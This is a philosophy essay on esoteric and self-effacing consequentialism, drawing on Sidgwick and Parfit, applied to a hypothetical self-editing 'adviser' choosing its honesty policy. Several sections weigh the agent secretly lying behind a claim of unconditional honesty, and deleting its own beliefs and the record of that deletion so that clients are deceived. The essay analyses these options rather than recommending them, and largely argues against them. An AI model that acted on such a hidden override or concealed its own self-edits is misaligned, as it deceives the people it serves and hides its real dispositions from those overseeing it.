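# Self-effacing consequentialism, esoteric morality and honesty in agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures

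## What are esoteric and self-effacing moral theories, and what must a self-editing agent decide?

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total benefits minus total burdens for everyone affected. If results settle which acts are right, they presumably also settle which beliefs and rules people should have. This creates a puzzle, because things might go better if people did not believe consequentialism, or if only a few did and kept quiet about what it permits. Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) is a classic statement of utilitarianism, thought that an exception to a public moral rule could be right provided it stayed secret. A century later, Derek Parfit argued that consequentialism might require people to stop believing it.

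Both ideas bear on honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), John Stuart Mill wrote to Sidgwick in 1867 asking what the exceptions to "the general duty of truth" ought to be, and complained that nobody had yet treated the question rationally and comprehensively. Mill was thinking of people, and the question changes somewhat for a self-editing agent, which can change its own decision procedure at will. Such an agent must decide both what to say today and what kind of speaker to be.

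### Judging acts and choosing them

Consequentialism can evaluate much more than acts. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) applies it to desires, dispositions, beliefs, the climate and even the colour of people's eyes. The best of any of these is whichever would make outcomes best, and the same standard applies to decision rules.

Nobody knows all the results of an act in advance, so an agent must mostly rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In Parfit's example, going West gives a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20, so the expected number saved is 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 40. Going East saves 30 for certain. The agent should go West, even though going West will most likely save only 20. Parfit distinguishes objectively right acts, which are best in fact, from subjectively right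 acts, which are best given the evidence. A doctor who prescribes something very likely to kill the patient deserves blame even if the patient recovers.

Some versions of consequentialism count deception as bad in itself, other things equal. But as Parfit points out, such a theory gives everyone the shared aim that there be less deception in the world, rather than giving each person the separate aim of never deceiving anyone. This makes lies harder to justify, but one lie that prevents five others would still be justified.

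The discussion so far concerns what makes acts right, which philosophers call the criterion of rightness. The method an agent uses to choose is its decision procedure, which is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* compares the two to physics and golf. The laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but a golfer who worked through them before each shot would play badly. Investment is a closer parallel. An investment is good if its total return is good, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund instead of trying to pick winners. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should calculate utilities before every act. The consequentialist criterion supports them because, by that criterion, calculating is wrong whenever it makes things worse.

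In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker holds that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but warns that it can be awkward to recommend the rules and then deny them any part in what makes acts right. For example, a consequentialist can adopt "never lie" as a decision procedure without believing that lying is always wrong. They may then face a case in which the procedure requires telling the truth but their criterion of rightness favours lying.

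### Theories that some people should not believe

*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) defines a moral theory as self-effacing if circumstances may arise in which it requires *every* agent it applies to not to subscribe to it, and as esoteric if circumstances may arise in which it requires *some* such agent not to. Philosophers often write that a theory "tells" or "requires" people to do something as shorthand for saying that the theory, together with the facts, implies that they ought to do it.

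Every self-effacing theory is therefore esoteric, but not the other way round. In a community of 100 people, if the best results would come from 95 of them believing ordinary morality while five went on believing consequentialism, then consequentialism is esoteric there, and Eggleston would call it only partially self-effacing. If the best results required all 100 to drop it, it would be fully self-effacing. Both definitions concern what *may* happen, so a theory can qualify even if nobody has ever been in the relevant circumstances.

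Self-effacement is easily confused with self-defeat. A theory is indirectly self-defeating when its aims are worse achieved if people are disposed always to pursue them. For instance, a community of constant calculators might be less happy than one whose members simply kept their promises. A theory is self-effacing when it requires people to stop believing it. Indirect self-defeat can lead to self-effacement, but it need not, because people may be able to change how they are disposed to act while still believing the theory.

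Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts against a theory. Some impose a publicity condition, which requires that everyone could accept a moral theory and openly acknowledge it. Esoteric theories fail this condition by definition.

An esoteric moral theory implies that some people should not believe it. Many theories that look esoteric are merely indirect. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, describes indirect theories as those that permit or advise agents to deliberate in terms other than the theory's own basic principle. In R. M. Hare's "two-level" utilitarianism, for example, people should mostly follow intuitive moral rules rather than reason from the principle of utility. Mill's "secondary principles" play a similar part, and a Kantian who reasons from a list of duties, without going back to the Categorical Imperative each time, is also being indirect.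 In all these cases, everyone may know the basic principle.

Cholbi defines an esoteric theory as one that gives some individuals sufficient reason not to "embrace" it, where embracing a theory means believing it and relying on it in deliberation. Taken literally, this includes indirect theories, since someone who believes a theory but doesn't reason from it has not embraced it. Cholbi later makes clear that belief separates the two, which is the sensible place to draw the line. Suppose a woman keeps every promise because she knows she is bad at estimating consequences, and she will explain this to anyone who asks. Her theory is indirect. It would be esoteric if she would stop keeping her promises once she learned the reason for keeping them, and the theory therefore required her not to learn it.

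### Lying, deceiving and withholding

"Honesty" covers several different things, and a rule about one may not cover the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying, on which to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it true. The statement itself can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. The definition also doesn't require that the listener be fooled.

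Deceiving does have to succeed. On the usual definition, it means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This can be done by any means, including a packed suitcase or a wedding ring worn by someone unmarried. A true statement can also deceive, and is then called a palter. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying.

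Withholding information is harder to classify. On the traditional definition, silence can't be a lie because it states nothing, unless the parties have agreed beforehand that it will stand for a statement. Whether it can be deception is contested. If someone hides a section of the newspaper so that a friend won't read about a distant earthquake, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would call this "negative" deception. Others reply that the friend is ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* sets out Ellin's intermediate position that deliberate withholding is deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. That test seems the most useful for advisers, since clients draw conclusions from what an adviser leaves out.

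Benevolent deception is deceiving people to benefit them. A consequentialist agent with good aims has more reason to consider it than any other kind of deception.

### The adviser and its options

Suppose an adviser handles 1,000 consultations. People ask it about their health, money and families, and they act on what it tells them. In almost all the consultations, the truth does at least as much good as any lie would. In a few, say five, a lie would do more good. In one of the five, a man in hospital after a car crash might ask whether his brother survived, when the truth would badly set back his recovery. The adviser is a consequentialist and wants its clients to do well, and it can install any decision procedure it likes before the first client arrives. It may not be able to tell which five consultations are the unusual ones.

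The adviser could install an unconditional commitment never to lie, whatever the consequences. It would then tell the man in hospital the truth or decline to answer. The adviser may well have chosen this rule for its consequences, but it would not weigh them again when he asks about his brother. It would still have to decide how much the rule covers. A ban on lying alone would allow silence and misleading true statements, while a ban on deception would rule out those statements and some silences.

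An adviser with a hidden override presents its honesty as unconditional but secretly makes an exception when it judges that a lie would do enough good. Parfit describes a self-interested version of this policy, in which a person appears trustworthy, keeps most promises to preserve that appearance, and secretly breaks a few when doing so benefits them. If the adviser tells a client "I never lie" and means to be believed, that statement is itself a lie on the traditional definition. This is true in all 1,000 consultations, including the 995 in which the rest of its advice is truthful.

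The override also depends on clients being unable to see it. Parfit imagines transparent people, whose blush or tone of voice always gives them away. More generally, an agent is transparent if others can read its real dispositions, and such an agent could not keep an override hidden for long.

A case-by-case agent weighs the consequences of deceiving each time the question comes up, and does not present its honesty as unconditional. It might reason that lying to the man in hospital would bring 10 units of benefit if he doesn't find out until he is well, and 40 units of harm if he finds out sooner, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The expected value of the lie is 10 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 5, compared with zero for the truth, so it lies. An adviser with a hidden override might tell this man the same lie, but the two policies differ in what their clients have been led to expect.

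Lastly, the adviser could announce in advance the kinds of case in which it might not tell the truth. The man in hospital would then have had fair warning, and he might trust good news about his brother less.

The arithmetic for a single lie does not settle which rule is best. As Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains, a disposition can have effects besides the acts it produces: it can change how other people behave towards the agent, and so what options the agent has in the first place. The value of a rule R therefore has two parts:

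V(R) = A(R) + D(R)

A(R) is the total value of what the adviser does under rule R across all consultations. D(R) is the value of all the other effects of having that rule, such as how many people come, how much they confide, and whether they believe the adviser's true answers. If each of the five lies is worth 5 units, A(R) is 25 units higher under a rule that permits exactly those lies than under one that permits none. The change in D(R) depends on what clients know or suspect about the adviser, so it can't be determined by examining the five cases.

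The terms "esoteric" and "self-effacing" apply to the adviser's consequentialism and what it requires people to believe for an option to work, not to the options themselves, which aren't moral theories. If the adviser follows "never lie" while still believing consequentialism and saying so, its theory is only indirect. If the adviser would keep to the rule only after erasing its own belief in consequentialism, then consequentialism requires at least one agent not to believe it, which makes it esoteric by Eggleston's definition. The theory is also esoteric if an override would work only as long as clients did not accept the principle behind it, because then the clients are the ones who should not believe the theory.

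### Why the power to self-edit matters

People can change their dispositions, but only slowly and indirectly. Parfit's examples include forming habits, changing jobs, moving house, reading certain books and having children. In one of his cases, a mother named Clare would save her own child rather than several strangers. She points out that she could not have lost her love for the child in time, even if losing it would have been for the best. Beliefs are even harder to change when the only reason for changing them is that the change would be useful. Parfit supposes that people would need hypnotists to do it, and that the hypnotists would have to make them forget the procedure, because nobody can keep a belief while remembering that they acquired it this way.

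What consequentialism requires of people depends on these limits. They should acquire or keep one of the best *possible* sets of motives, where Parfit uses "possible" to mean causally possible given human nature and the nature of the particular person. For most people, that leaves few options. Chappell imagines a pill that would add one by making whoever took it always keep promises. A purely self-interested traveller stranded in the desert would have good reason to take it, since a driver who could see that the traveller's promise of a reward was now sincere would give him a lift.

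A self-editing agent can change itself in the ways such pills would. It can't use Clare's defence that she could not have changed in time, so whichever rule it ends up with is one that it chose or chose to leave in place. It may also be able to change the rule without changing the belief, whereas a person might have to give up both. But the same power makes its commitments less secure than a person's. Someone who has spent ten years becoming honest can't undo that work in an afternoon, but the adviser can, unless it also gives up the power to edit that rule.

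## When did Sidgwick think a secret exception to honesty could be right?

In about two pages near the end of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) gives the classic argument for secret exceptions of the kind that a hidden override makes. He prepares for this argument in an earlier chapter on truthfulness, where he considers whether most people really accept an absolute rule against lying and thinks they don't.

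### Untruths that most people accept

For Sidgwick, speaking truthfully means using words that the speaker expects to give the particular listener a true belief. A man who says he has "great pleasure in accepting" a tiresome invitation therefore tells no lie, because everyone understands the phrase as politeness. "Not at home" is a harder case, because most callers know that it may mean "unwilling to see you", but a visitor from the country might take it literally.

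Other accepted untruths do deceive people. Sidgwick remarks that if we may kill to defend ourselves, it would be strange if we could not also lie to do so. His contemporaries thought a barrister over-scrupulous if he refused to say what he knew to be false when instructed to say it. Most would lie to an invalid to prevent a dangerous shock, and nobody hesitated to tell children fictions about matters they were better off not knowing. In *The Ethics of Religious Conformity*, a lecture of 1895, Sidgwick says he would not hesitate to lie to a murderer pursuing a victim. He would also deceive a burglar about the family silver if he thought it prudent, and lie to an invalid on a doctor's orders. So he would presumably have told the man in hospital that his brother was alive, if the doctor had asked him to.

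It is hard to find one principle that covers all these cases. If people forfeit their right to the truth by attacking others, that would explain why we may deceive the murderer and the burglar, but not the invalid, who has forfeited nothing. Sidgwick argues that once we allow any benevolent deception, we can decide how far to allow it only by weighing the gain from each deception against the danger to people's confidence in one another. In his view, this is a consequentialist calculation, and ordinary moral opinion leads to it even without consequentialist arguments.

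People also disagree about what the rule against lying covers. Some hold that a person guarding a secret must not state a falsehood but may "turn a question aside", or even mislead the questioner by other means. Others reply that if we are going to deceive someone, objecting to one method more than another is mere formalism. By contrast, some religious people hold that we may state fictions as facts if they lead the hearer to an important truth. Given this disagreement, Sidgwick concludes that veracity can't be a moral axiom.

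Leslie Stephen had suggested that the real rule is "Be trustworthy", and that "Lie not" is only its usual outward form. Sidgwick objects that the murderer must also have trusted the speaker, or the lie would not have worked. We therefore can't use Stephen's rule to decide whose trust to disappoint. The rule wouldn't help the adviser either, because the man in hospital trusts the adviser both to tell him the truth and to look after him.

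### Would permitted lies still work?

Some moralists thought another argument proved an absolute duty to tell the truth. They said that a rule permitting lies in certain circumstances would defeat itself, because if everyone knew the rule, nobody would believe what they heard in those circumstances, and the lies would be useless.

Sidgwick argues that a loss of trust is sometimes desirable, because legitimate secrets are safer if people expect lies in reply to questions they have no right to ask. He also argues that people go on believing things they have reason to doubt. For example, jurors know that a barrister's job is to say whatever will help the client, yet a skilful barrister can often persuade them that he sincerely believes the client innocent.

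His remaining answer matters most for secret exceptions. Sidgwick accepts that whatever is right for one person is right for everyone in similar conditions. But he says those conditions may include the agent's knowledge that few people accept the maxim behind the act, and a reasoned conviction that the act won't make the maxim much more popular. The principle then implies only that anyone may tell such a lie if they are sincerely convinced that few will imitate it. If many people did imitate it, nobody could still be convinced of this, and the lie would no longer be permitted. The danger of imitation is therefore a strong reason to tell the truth, but not a conclusive one.

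### Exceptions for everyone and exceptions for a few

Many exceptions to honesty need no secrecy. Suppose a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Sidgwick notes that misleading the questioner is useful here, and that the ballot would be better protected if people came to distrust all such answers. The man can want everyone to follow his rule, which is only slightly more complicated than the simple rule about lying that it replaces.

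The case is different when the agent would not want others to act as he does. It would be a disaster if everyone refused to have children, but no one blames a particular person for staying celibate, because enough other people want families. Could a utilitarian justify a convenient lie by saying that enough other people will still tell the truth?

Sidgwick thinks this reasoning may be sound but can seldom apply. The desire for children doesn't weaken when people agree that celibacy is permissible, but the feeling against lying includes a belief that lying is wrong, so it would fade if people agreed that anyone may lie who likes. A lie of this sort is therefore safe only while other people still hold the belief that the liar has given up. Nobody could justify one in a community of enlightened utilitarians, since nobody would have grounds for expecting the others to behave differently. Somebody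 in actual society might, but Sidgwick says that the circumstances are "very rare" in which a conscientious person could be sure enough of doing no harm.

### What may be right only in secret

The esoteric passage, on pages 489 and 490, is mostly about a less suspicious group of exceptions. They would be good rules for anyone in certain unusual circumstances or with unusual intellect or character, and enlightened utilitarians would all accept them. But in practice, the people who hear about them may misapply them or conclude that the ordinary rule was never serious. The harm an exception does therefore depends on who learns of it, so Sidgwick thinks the amount of publicity can affect whether an act is right.

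Sidgwick states his four conclusions abstractly, but an example makes them easier to follow. If a rule allowed doctors to lie to patients in danger of a fatal shock, careful doctors would do good by following it, while careless ones would use it to avoid awkward conversations.

- A doctor may be right to tell such a lie, and to recommend it privately to a colleague, but wrong to argue for it in the newspapers.
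- A medical school may be right to teach the rule openly to experienced physicians and wrong to teach it to first-year students.
- The lie may be right if hardly anyone will hear of it, and wrong in front of a crowded ward.
- If the doctor can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, the lie may be right even though it would be wrong to recommend it to a single colleague, whether by advice or by example.

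In the last case, the doctor acts on a rule that he would teach to nobody.

Sidgwick admits that these conclusions are paradoxical, because most people believe that secrecy can't make an act good if it would be bad when done openly. He also thinks this belief is useful. Social disapproval can only restrain conduct that comes to light, and people are already inclined to hide their wrongdoing, so it would be unwise to give them a moral excuse for doing so. Concealment also usually damages the agent's habit of telling the truth.

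If it is useful for people to believe that secrecy never makes an act right, a utilitarian who knows better should not correct them. Sidgwick therefore concludes that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept "comparatively secret", as should the doctrine that an esoteric morality is expedient. If these views are too hard to keep secret, he thinks it may be best for the public to reject them. He adds that ordinary people might even do better to avoid utilitarianism altogether, because its calculations are so vague and complicated that they would get bad results from it.

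So it may be right for one person to do something and also useful for everyone around him to condemn it. A utilitarian can't sincerely join in the condemnation, but he may leave it unchallenged. Sidgwick finds something similar in ordinary opinion about rebellion. Most people think that rebellions are sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist them and punish the leaders if they fail, since otherwise there would be too many rebellions. Even so, Sidgwick regards lasting disagreement of this kind as a serious evil. He expects an enlightened utilitarian to try to end it, either by defending the exception openly or by getting people to stop making it. He thinks the second will be needed more often, because most such exceptions suit the individuals who make them rather than the community.

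Bernard Williams later attacked the passage as "Government House utilitarianism", while *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends it. It seems inconsistent for Sidgwick to have published an argument for secrecy, but his wording may allow it. He only asks for comparative secrecy, and he observes in a footnote that people tolerate disturbing opinions in books that they would think it wrong to express in public speeches. Most people were also unlikely to come across a few pages in a treatise of some 500.

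### The override and the regress

An adviser that announced "I may lie to patients in danger of a shock" would be making an exception like the one for the ballot, which anyone may know about and adopt. The announcement might make the lie somewhat less effective, but it could perhaps still work if frightened patients are like Sidgwick's jurors. A hidden override, by contrast, relies on clients believing that no such exception exists, so it belongs with the acts that Sidgwick thought could be right only in secret.

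For the override to work, the adviser has to hide the lie, its policy of telling such lies, and its belief that such a policy can be right. If the man in hospital knows that the adviser lies when it thinks the truth would be dangerous, he will give little weight to its assurance that his brother is alive. If he knows only that the adviser believes good agents should sometimes keep secret exceptions to honesty, he still has reason to suspect one here. And if he asks whether the adviser would tell him about an exception if it had one, answering truthfully would do as much damage as confessing to one.

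The regress need not go on forever, because one large concealment can cover all the smaller ones. The adviser could pretend to believe in ordinary morality and never to entertain such ideas. Sidgwick similarly suggested that people might keep away from the whole system. But an adviser with an override, unlike one that never lies, can hardly give any client an honest account of its moral views. Keeping quiet about them would not make it honest, since it has already presented its honesty as unconditional.

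### How Sidgwick treated his own case

In 1869, Sidgwick resigned his fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the post required him to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, and he could no longer do so in good conscience. He later said that he had worked out much of the thought in the *Methods* while struggling with this decision. He kept teaching at Cambridge and regained a full fellowship in 1885, when the college no longer required a religious pledge.

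Sidgwick refused to declare a belief he didn't have, but he didn't think honesty required him to voice every belief he did have. The encyclopedia also reports that he apparently came to believe that further open attacks on organised religion would not promote the general happiness, and he stopped making them. His refusal suggests that he did not read his two pages as a general licence to lie, though it is a single case, and a lie told to keep his own post would have been a poor candidate for a benevolent exception anyway.

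Sidgwick was just as strict with the clergy. In *Clerical Veracity*, he considers priests who recited a creed affirming the virgin birth while believing that Jesus had two human parents. Hastings Rashdall, a philosopher and clergyman, had argued that such a priest did enough if he told his bishop and the incumbent of his parish, and let his congregation gather his views from the general tenor of his teaching. Sidgwick answered that telling the bishop and the incumbent privately would only make them "accomplices in deception", and that the priest had to state his meaning publicly. By the same reasoning, an adviser that disclosed its override to a supervisor but not to its clients would still be deceiving the clients.

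### Which restraints still bind a self-editing agent?

An agent's power to edit itself does little to stop other people from finding things out. It might remove the adviser's blush, but the man in hospital will still learn that his brother is dead. In the 1895 lecture, Sidgwick imagines a high-minded thinker who regards most of mankind as invalids in need of comforting fictions. He grants that such a person could perhaps have supported a false theology in Paraguay under the Jesuits, where a few educated men taught a docile population. In a country where everyone reads and anyone can print, he says, "The secret must leak out". The deceiver would then have damaged other people's habits of truth-speaking and gained nothing by it, and the damage would be greater the better his character. Sidgwick is arguing against systematic falsehood, which he treats much more severely than a single lie to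 a burglar. A standing policy that covers 1,000 clients seems closer to the false theology than to the single lie.

The common opinion against secret exceptions also remains just as useful, because it is in other people's minds. The adviser might remove any unease it feels about its own override, but it would still need its clients to go on condemning secret lies by advisers, including the kind it tells, because their condemnation helps keep other advisers honest.

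Lying can also damage the agent's own habits. In a person, one well-meant lie makes the next one easier, and a doctor who deceives patients for their own good may later deceive them to save trouble. The adviser could avoid this by installing a procedure that permits the five lies and leaves its conduct in the other consultations unchanged. Sidgwick gives a reason for thinking this legitimate. He warns that people who break with customary morality may weaken habits that help reason resist passion and appetite, but he replies that acting rationally is the best habit of all, and that a reasonable being should bring its other impulses into line with it. If the edit works as intended, the risk to the adviser's habits no longer counts against the lies. But the adviser also loses some protection against its own errors, because a habit of truthfulness would have held it back on occasions when its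 reasoning was mistaken.

Self-editing agents would find it harder to be sure that few others will do the same. A human utilitarian can count on most people to keep their feeling against lying, whatever the arguments, but self-editing agents might have no such feeling left. If 100 advisers start from the same principle and each can install whatever rule it favours, an adviser that finds a good argument for a hidden override should expect the other 99 to find it too. If all 100 installed it, there would be 500 secret lies in 100,000 consultations, and clients who compared notes would learn to doubt all the advisers. On Sidgwick's terms, an adviser could justify the override only if it had good reason to believe that most of the others would not adopt one.

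## When would consequentialism tell an agent to stop believing it?

Sidgwick's secret exceptions concern what an agent should let other people know. Parfit asks what the agent itself should believe. In the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that the world might go worse if everyone always tried to do the most good. He then considers whether consequentialists might, for similar reasons, have to give up consequentialism.

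### Why a world of pure do-gooders might go worse

Parfit uses the phrase "pure do-gooder" for someone who is always disposed to try to make outcomes as good as possible. He thinks things might go worse if everyone were like this than if people had certain other motives. This could be true even if everyone always did the best act open to them, because the harm would come from their disposition rather than their acts.

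Part of the harm would be lost happiness, since most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the desire to work well. A father who was a pure do-gooder would read to his daughter only on evenings when he could do nothing more useful for anyone in the world, which would be rare. Parfit allows that pure do-gooders might not make the world worse than it is now, but he is comparing them with people who have the best motives humans could have.

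Parfit also thinks that people who want to do something easily deceive themselves about its effects. Someone who wants a rival dead can come to believe that the death would be for the best. It would therefore be better if people were strongly disposed not to kill, and if this disposition gave way only when they believed that killing would make the outcome very much better. He says that similar but weaker claims apply to deception. A doctor who dreads an awkward conversation may persuade himself that the truth would harm the patient.

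This reasoning supports a strong reluctance to lie, but not a commitment never to lie. The case-by-case adviser lied to the man in hospital because it calculated that lying had an expected value of 5 units. An adviser that lied only for an expected gain of at least 20 units would have told him the truth, but it would still lie when the expected gain was that large.

An agent can have this problem without any bad motives. Fullhart (2023) points out in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that people may produce better results by following rules of thumb because their own estimates of the consequences are wrong more often than the rules are.

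Parfit thinks a world of pure do-gooders would probably go worse, but he doesn't try to prove it and is more interested in what would follow if it were true. He also doubts that most people could become pure do-gooders, which is why the philosopher J. L. Mackie called act utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy". But even if they couldn't, they would still have to ask which of the motives available to them would be best.

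The answer for one person may differ from the answer for everyone. Because most people are not pure do-gooders, a great deal of easily preventable suffering remains, and one more pure do-gooder might do a lot of good. Such a person would rely on others to maintain the attachments he gives up, much as Sidgwick's celibate relies on others to have families.

### Why the theory does not fail in its own terms

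Parfit argues that consequentialism applies to motives as well as acts. If being a pure do-gooder would make things worse, the theory implies that it is wrong to become one, or to remain one if one can change. This is his reply to the objection that consequentialism condemns itself because people who believe it and act on it could make things worse by its own standard.

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) objects that this kind of defence is based only on the consequences of the acts a theory recommends, although theories evaluate dispositions too. His main target is the view that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. As Parfit states that view, the supremely rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself overall, but many people would be better off without this disposition. Adams asks why anyone who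 learned this should go on caring about being rational. The objection has less force against consequentialism, because consequentialism doesn't rank the pure do-gooder's disposition highest.

A theory would have a more serious problem if people made things worse by successfully following it. Parfit calls this direct self-defeat, and thinks that ordinary morality suffers from it. He imagines poor fishermen who can each feed their own children slightly better by catching as many fish as possible. If they all do this, the stock declines and all the children go hungry. Chappell considers it one of Parfit's most interesting results that common-sense morality is at greater risk of problematic self-defeat than consequentialism. But Arthur Kuflik argued in 1986 that common-sense morality needs no correction, because it already tells the fishermen to try to agree on a limit and forbids any of them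 to cheat once enough of the others are keeping to it. Adams reports that Parfit granted this point the same year.

### Can an agent choose motives better than it chooses acts?

Parfit's defence assumes that people who are bad at choosing acts can do better by choosing dispositions. Wiland, in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008), denies that this assumption is safe. Whatever prevents people from achieving a theory's aims when they try to act on it may also prevent them when they try to adopt the dispositions it recommends. On this view, the problem is in the nature of choosing, and it matters little whether people are choosing acts or dispositions.

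Wiland (2010), in *The Limits of Maximization*, makes the same argument about decision procedures. Consequentialists often tell people to adopt a non-consequentialist procedure, such as "never lie", for its benefits. But someone who does this is choosing procedures by their consequences, just as a direct consequentialist chooses acts. Suppose the adviser tends to overrate the good that its lies would do. If it compares "never lie" with "lie when it would do a lot of good", it will overrate the second procedure for the same reason. Choosing a procedure for choosing procedures doesn't solve the problem, since the adviser might make the same mistake there.

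This is a good objection to the idea that moving up a level guarantees an improvement. But the errors need not be equally large at both levels. The adviser can choose its rule before it meets any clients, using records of how 1,000 earlier consultations went, whereas it has to decide about a particular lie quickly, with a distressed man in front of it. In *What are the Problems (if any) of Self-Effacing Moral Theories?*, Akiba (2016) argues, in reply to similar worries, that experience can give us reasonable beliefs about which way of deliberating would best achieve a theory's aims, even though we can't be certain. Akiba adds that people who apply a theory directly also have to guess which act it favours.

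Wiland's objection may be more serious for a self-editing agent than for a person. Most people got their reluctance to lie from their upbringing, not from estimating its consequences, so errors in their own estimates did not affect it. The adviser selects all its rules itself, so a single bias could distort every one of them.

### Clare and blameless wrongdoing

Suppose consequentialists do acquire the best motives they can. Parfit illustrates what happens next with Clare, the mother whose love for her child would lead her to save him rather than several strangers. In a milder version, which he calls Clare's Decision, she gives her child some benefit when she could instead give much greater benefits to an unfortunate stranger.

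Clare is a consequentialist. She may think parental love is good in itself, and count this in the child's favour, but she still believes she has made the outcome worse and so has acted wrongly. She also believes it would be wrong to rid herself of the love that made her do it. Suppose that over her lifetime this love does 1,000 units of good and, through choices like this one, 100 units of harm, and that she can't have the love without the harm. She ought to keep the love, even though it will sometimes lead her to do what she thinks is wrong.

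Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. The act is wrong, but Clare is not a bad person, and she should not feel remorse or resolve to act differently next time.

One objection is that Clare could have avoided the harm. A surgeon giving the best possible treatment can't avoid causing pain, but Clare made a separate and voluntary choice. She answers that she would have chosen differently only if her motives had been different, and other motives would have made things worse overall. If this answer relies too heavily on determinism, she can say instead that her motives make it very hard to help the stranger, and that she is bad only in a very weak sense.

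Another objection is that no theory can demand the impossible. It would be wrong for Clare to remain or become a pure do-gooder, but if she doesn't, she will sometimes act wrongly later, so she can't avoid acting wrongly. Clare replies that the plausible part of the principle "ought implies can" concerns blame. It is hard to believe that people could be unable to avoid acts for which they deserve blame, but consequentialism doesn't imply that this could happen.

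Adams finds this unconvincing. He accepts that a good motive can reduce the blame for a wrong act. But he asks what it means to call Clare's act "morally wrong" if she is fully responsible for it and yet should feel no remorse at all. A consequentialist might answer that it means some other act would have served the ends of morality better. Adams objects that this makes the consequentialist account of wrongness true by definition, and that the definition isn't plausible. He seems right that Clare means less by "wrong" than most people do. But she is still acknowledging a real loss, since the stranger went without something she could have provided.

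Blameless wrongdoing can also arise from a disposition not to harm people. In another of Parfit's examples, Clare correctly believes that killing a certain person would make the outcome better, but refrains because she is strongly disposed not to kill. An adviser that has installed the rule "never lie" could be in the same position. When it tells the man in hospital that his brother is dead, it may believe both that a lie would have been better and that it would be wrong to remove the rule that prevented the lie.

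### From changing motives to changing beliefs

So far Clare has gone on believing consequentialism. But perhaps people could not, in practice, believe both that they often act wrongly and that they need not feel bad about it. Their desire to avoid wrongdoing might survive only if they thought it should override all their other desires and felt remorse when it didn't. Parfit doubts this, but he works out what would follow if it were true.

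He takes theft as his example. On some versions of consequentialism, stealing is bad only when it makes the outcome worse. It might nevertheless be best if people were strongly disposed not to steal, believed that stealing was wrong in itself, and felt remorse when they stole. The corresponding argument about lying would go as follows:

1. The outcome would be best if the agent had a very firm disposition not to lie.
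2. The agent can have this disposition only if it believes that lying is wrong in itself.
3. The benefits of the disposition exceed all the costs of acquiring and holding the belief.
4. The agent therefore ought to make itself believe that lying is wrong in itself.

If lying is bad only because of its effects, the belief in step 4 is false. It also conflicts with consequentialism, so an agent that acquired it would have to give up consequentialism, at least about lying. If similar arguments applied to everyone, and to enough other kinds of act, consequentialism would be self-effacing.

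Step 2 is the weak point. Akiba, who defends self-effacing theories, describes three ways continuing to believe a theory might interfere with following a different rule. The theory might distract people from details the rule requires them to notice. It might tempt them to suspend the rule, as when a utilitarian who follows "don't lie" feels sure that a particular lie would do more good. And it might make the rule seem pointless. Someone who believes he has a duty to repay every favour twice over, but tries only to repay favours in kind, may come to despise his modest efforts and give them up.

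The second danger is the most relevant to honesty. But people can act on a principle they don't believe. In an example Akiba borrows from the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, a complaints clerk works on the assumption that the customer is always right, while knowing that this is false. An agent that could treat "lying is always wrong" in the same way would not need to believe it. Whether step 2 is true therefore depends on the agent's psychology.

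Parfit expects the new morality to be an improved version of the one people hold now. It might require the rich to give away a quarter or even half of their incomes, whereas they actually gave less than one per cent. Hypnosis and forgetting might bring about the change in one generation, but the next would need a different upbringing, and someone would have to hide the process from future historians.

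A self-editing agent could delete both its belief in consequentialism and the record of the deletion. It could then tell clients that lying is wrong in itself without lying, because it would believe what it said. But before the edit, it knew it was arranging for its clients to hear a claim it thought false. If it intended them to believe the claim, the edit was an act of deception, even though no later statement was a lie.

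### Once the cord is cut

Parfit doubts that consequentialism would ever be wholly self-effacing, mainly because circumstances change. Suppose everyone replaces consequentialism with whatever morality would now have the best effects, and later forgets why they adopted it. New technology might then make that morality harmful. People who still believed consequentialism would see a reason to revise it, but these people simply believe their new morality and would not revise it even if it made a nuclear war more likely. Once "the cord is cut", as Parfit puts it, the long-term results might be much worse, however good the effects were at first.

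The adviser might run into the same trouble. Suppose it has erased its consequentialism and now believes that lying is always wrong. A new government then asks it whether each of its clients belongs to a banned party, and treats a refusal to answer as a yes. The adviser adopted its rule for the good of its clients, and the rule no longer serves them. But it has forgotten why it adopted the rule, so it doesn't have that reason to change it.

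As a precaution, Parfit suggests that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep convincing evidence of what everyone else had done. They would not need any special status, and if things went well, they would do nothing. If the new morality became disastrous, they could produce their evidence. People would then learn that their moral beliefs came from self-deception, and would give them up in time to prevent the disaster. Consequentialism would then be only partly self-effacing, and also esoteric.

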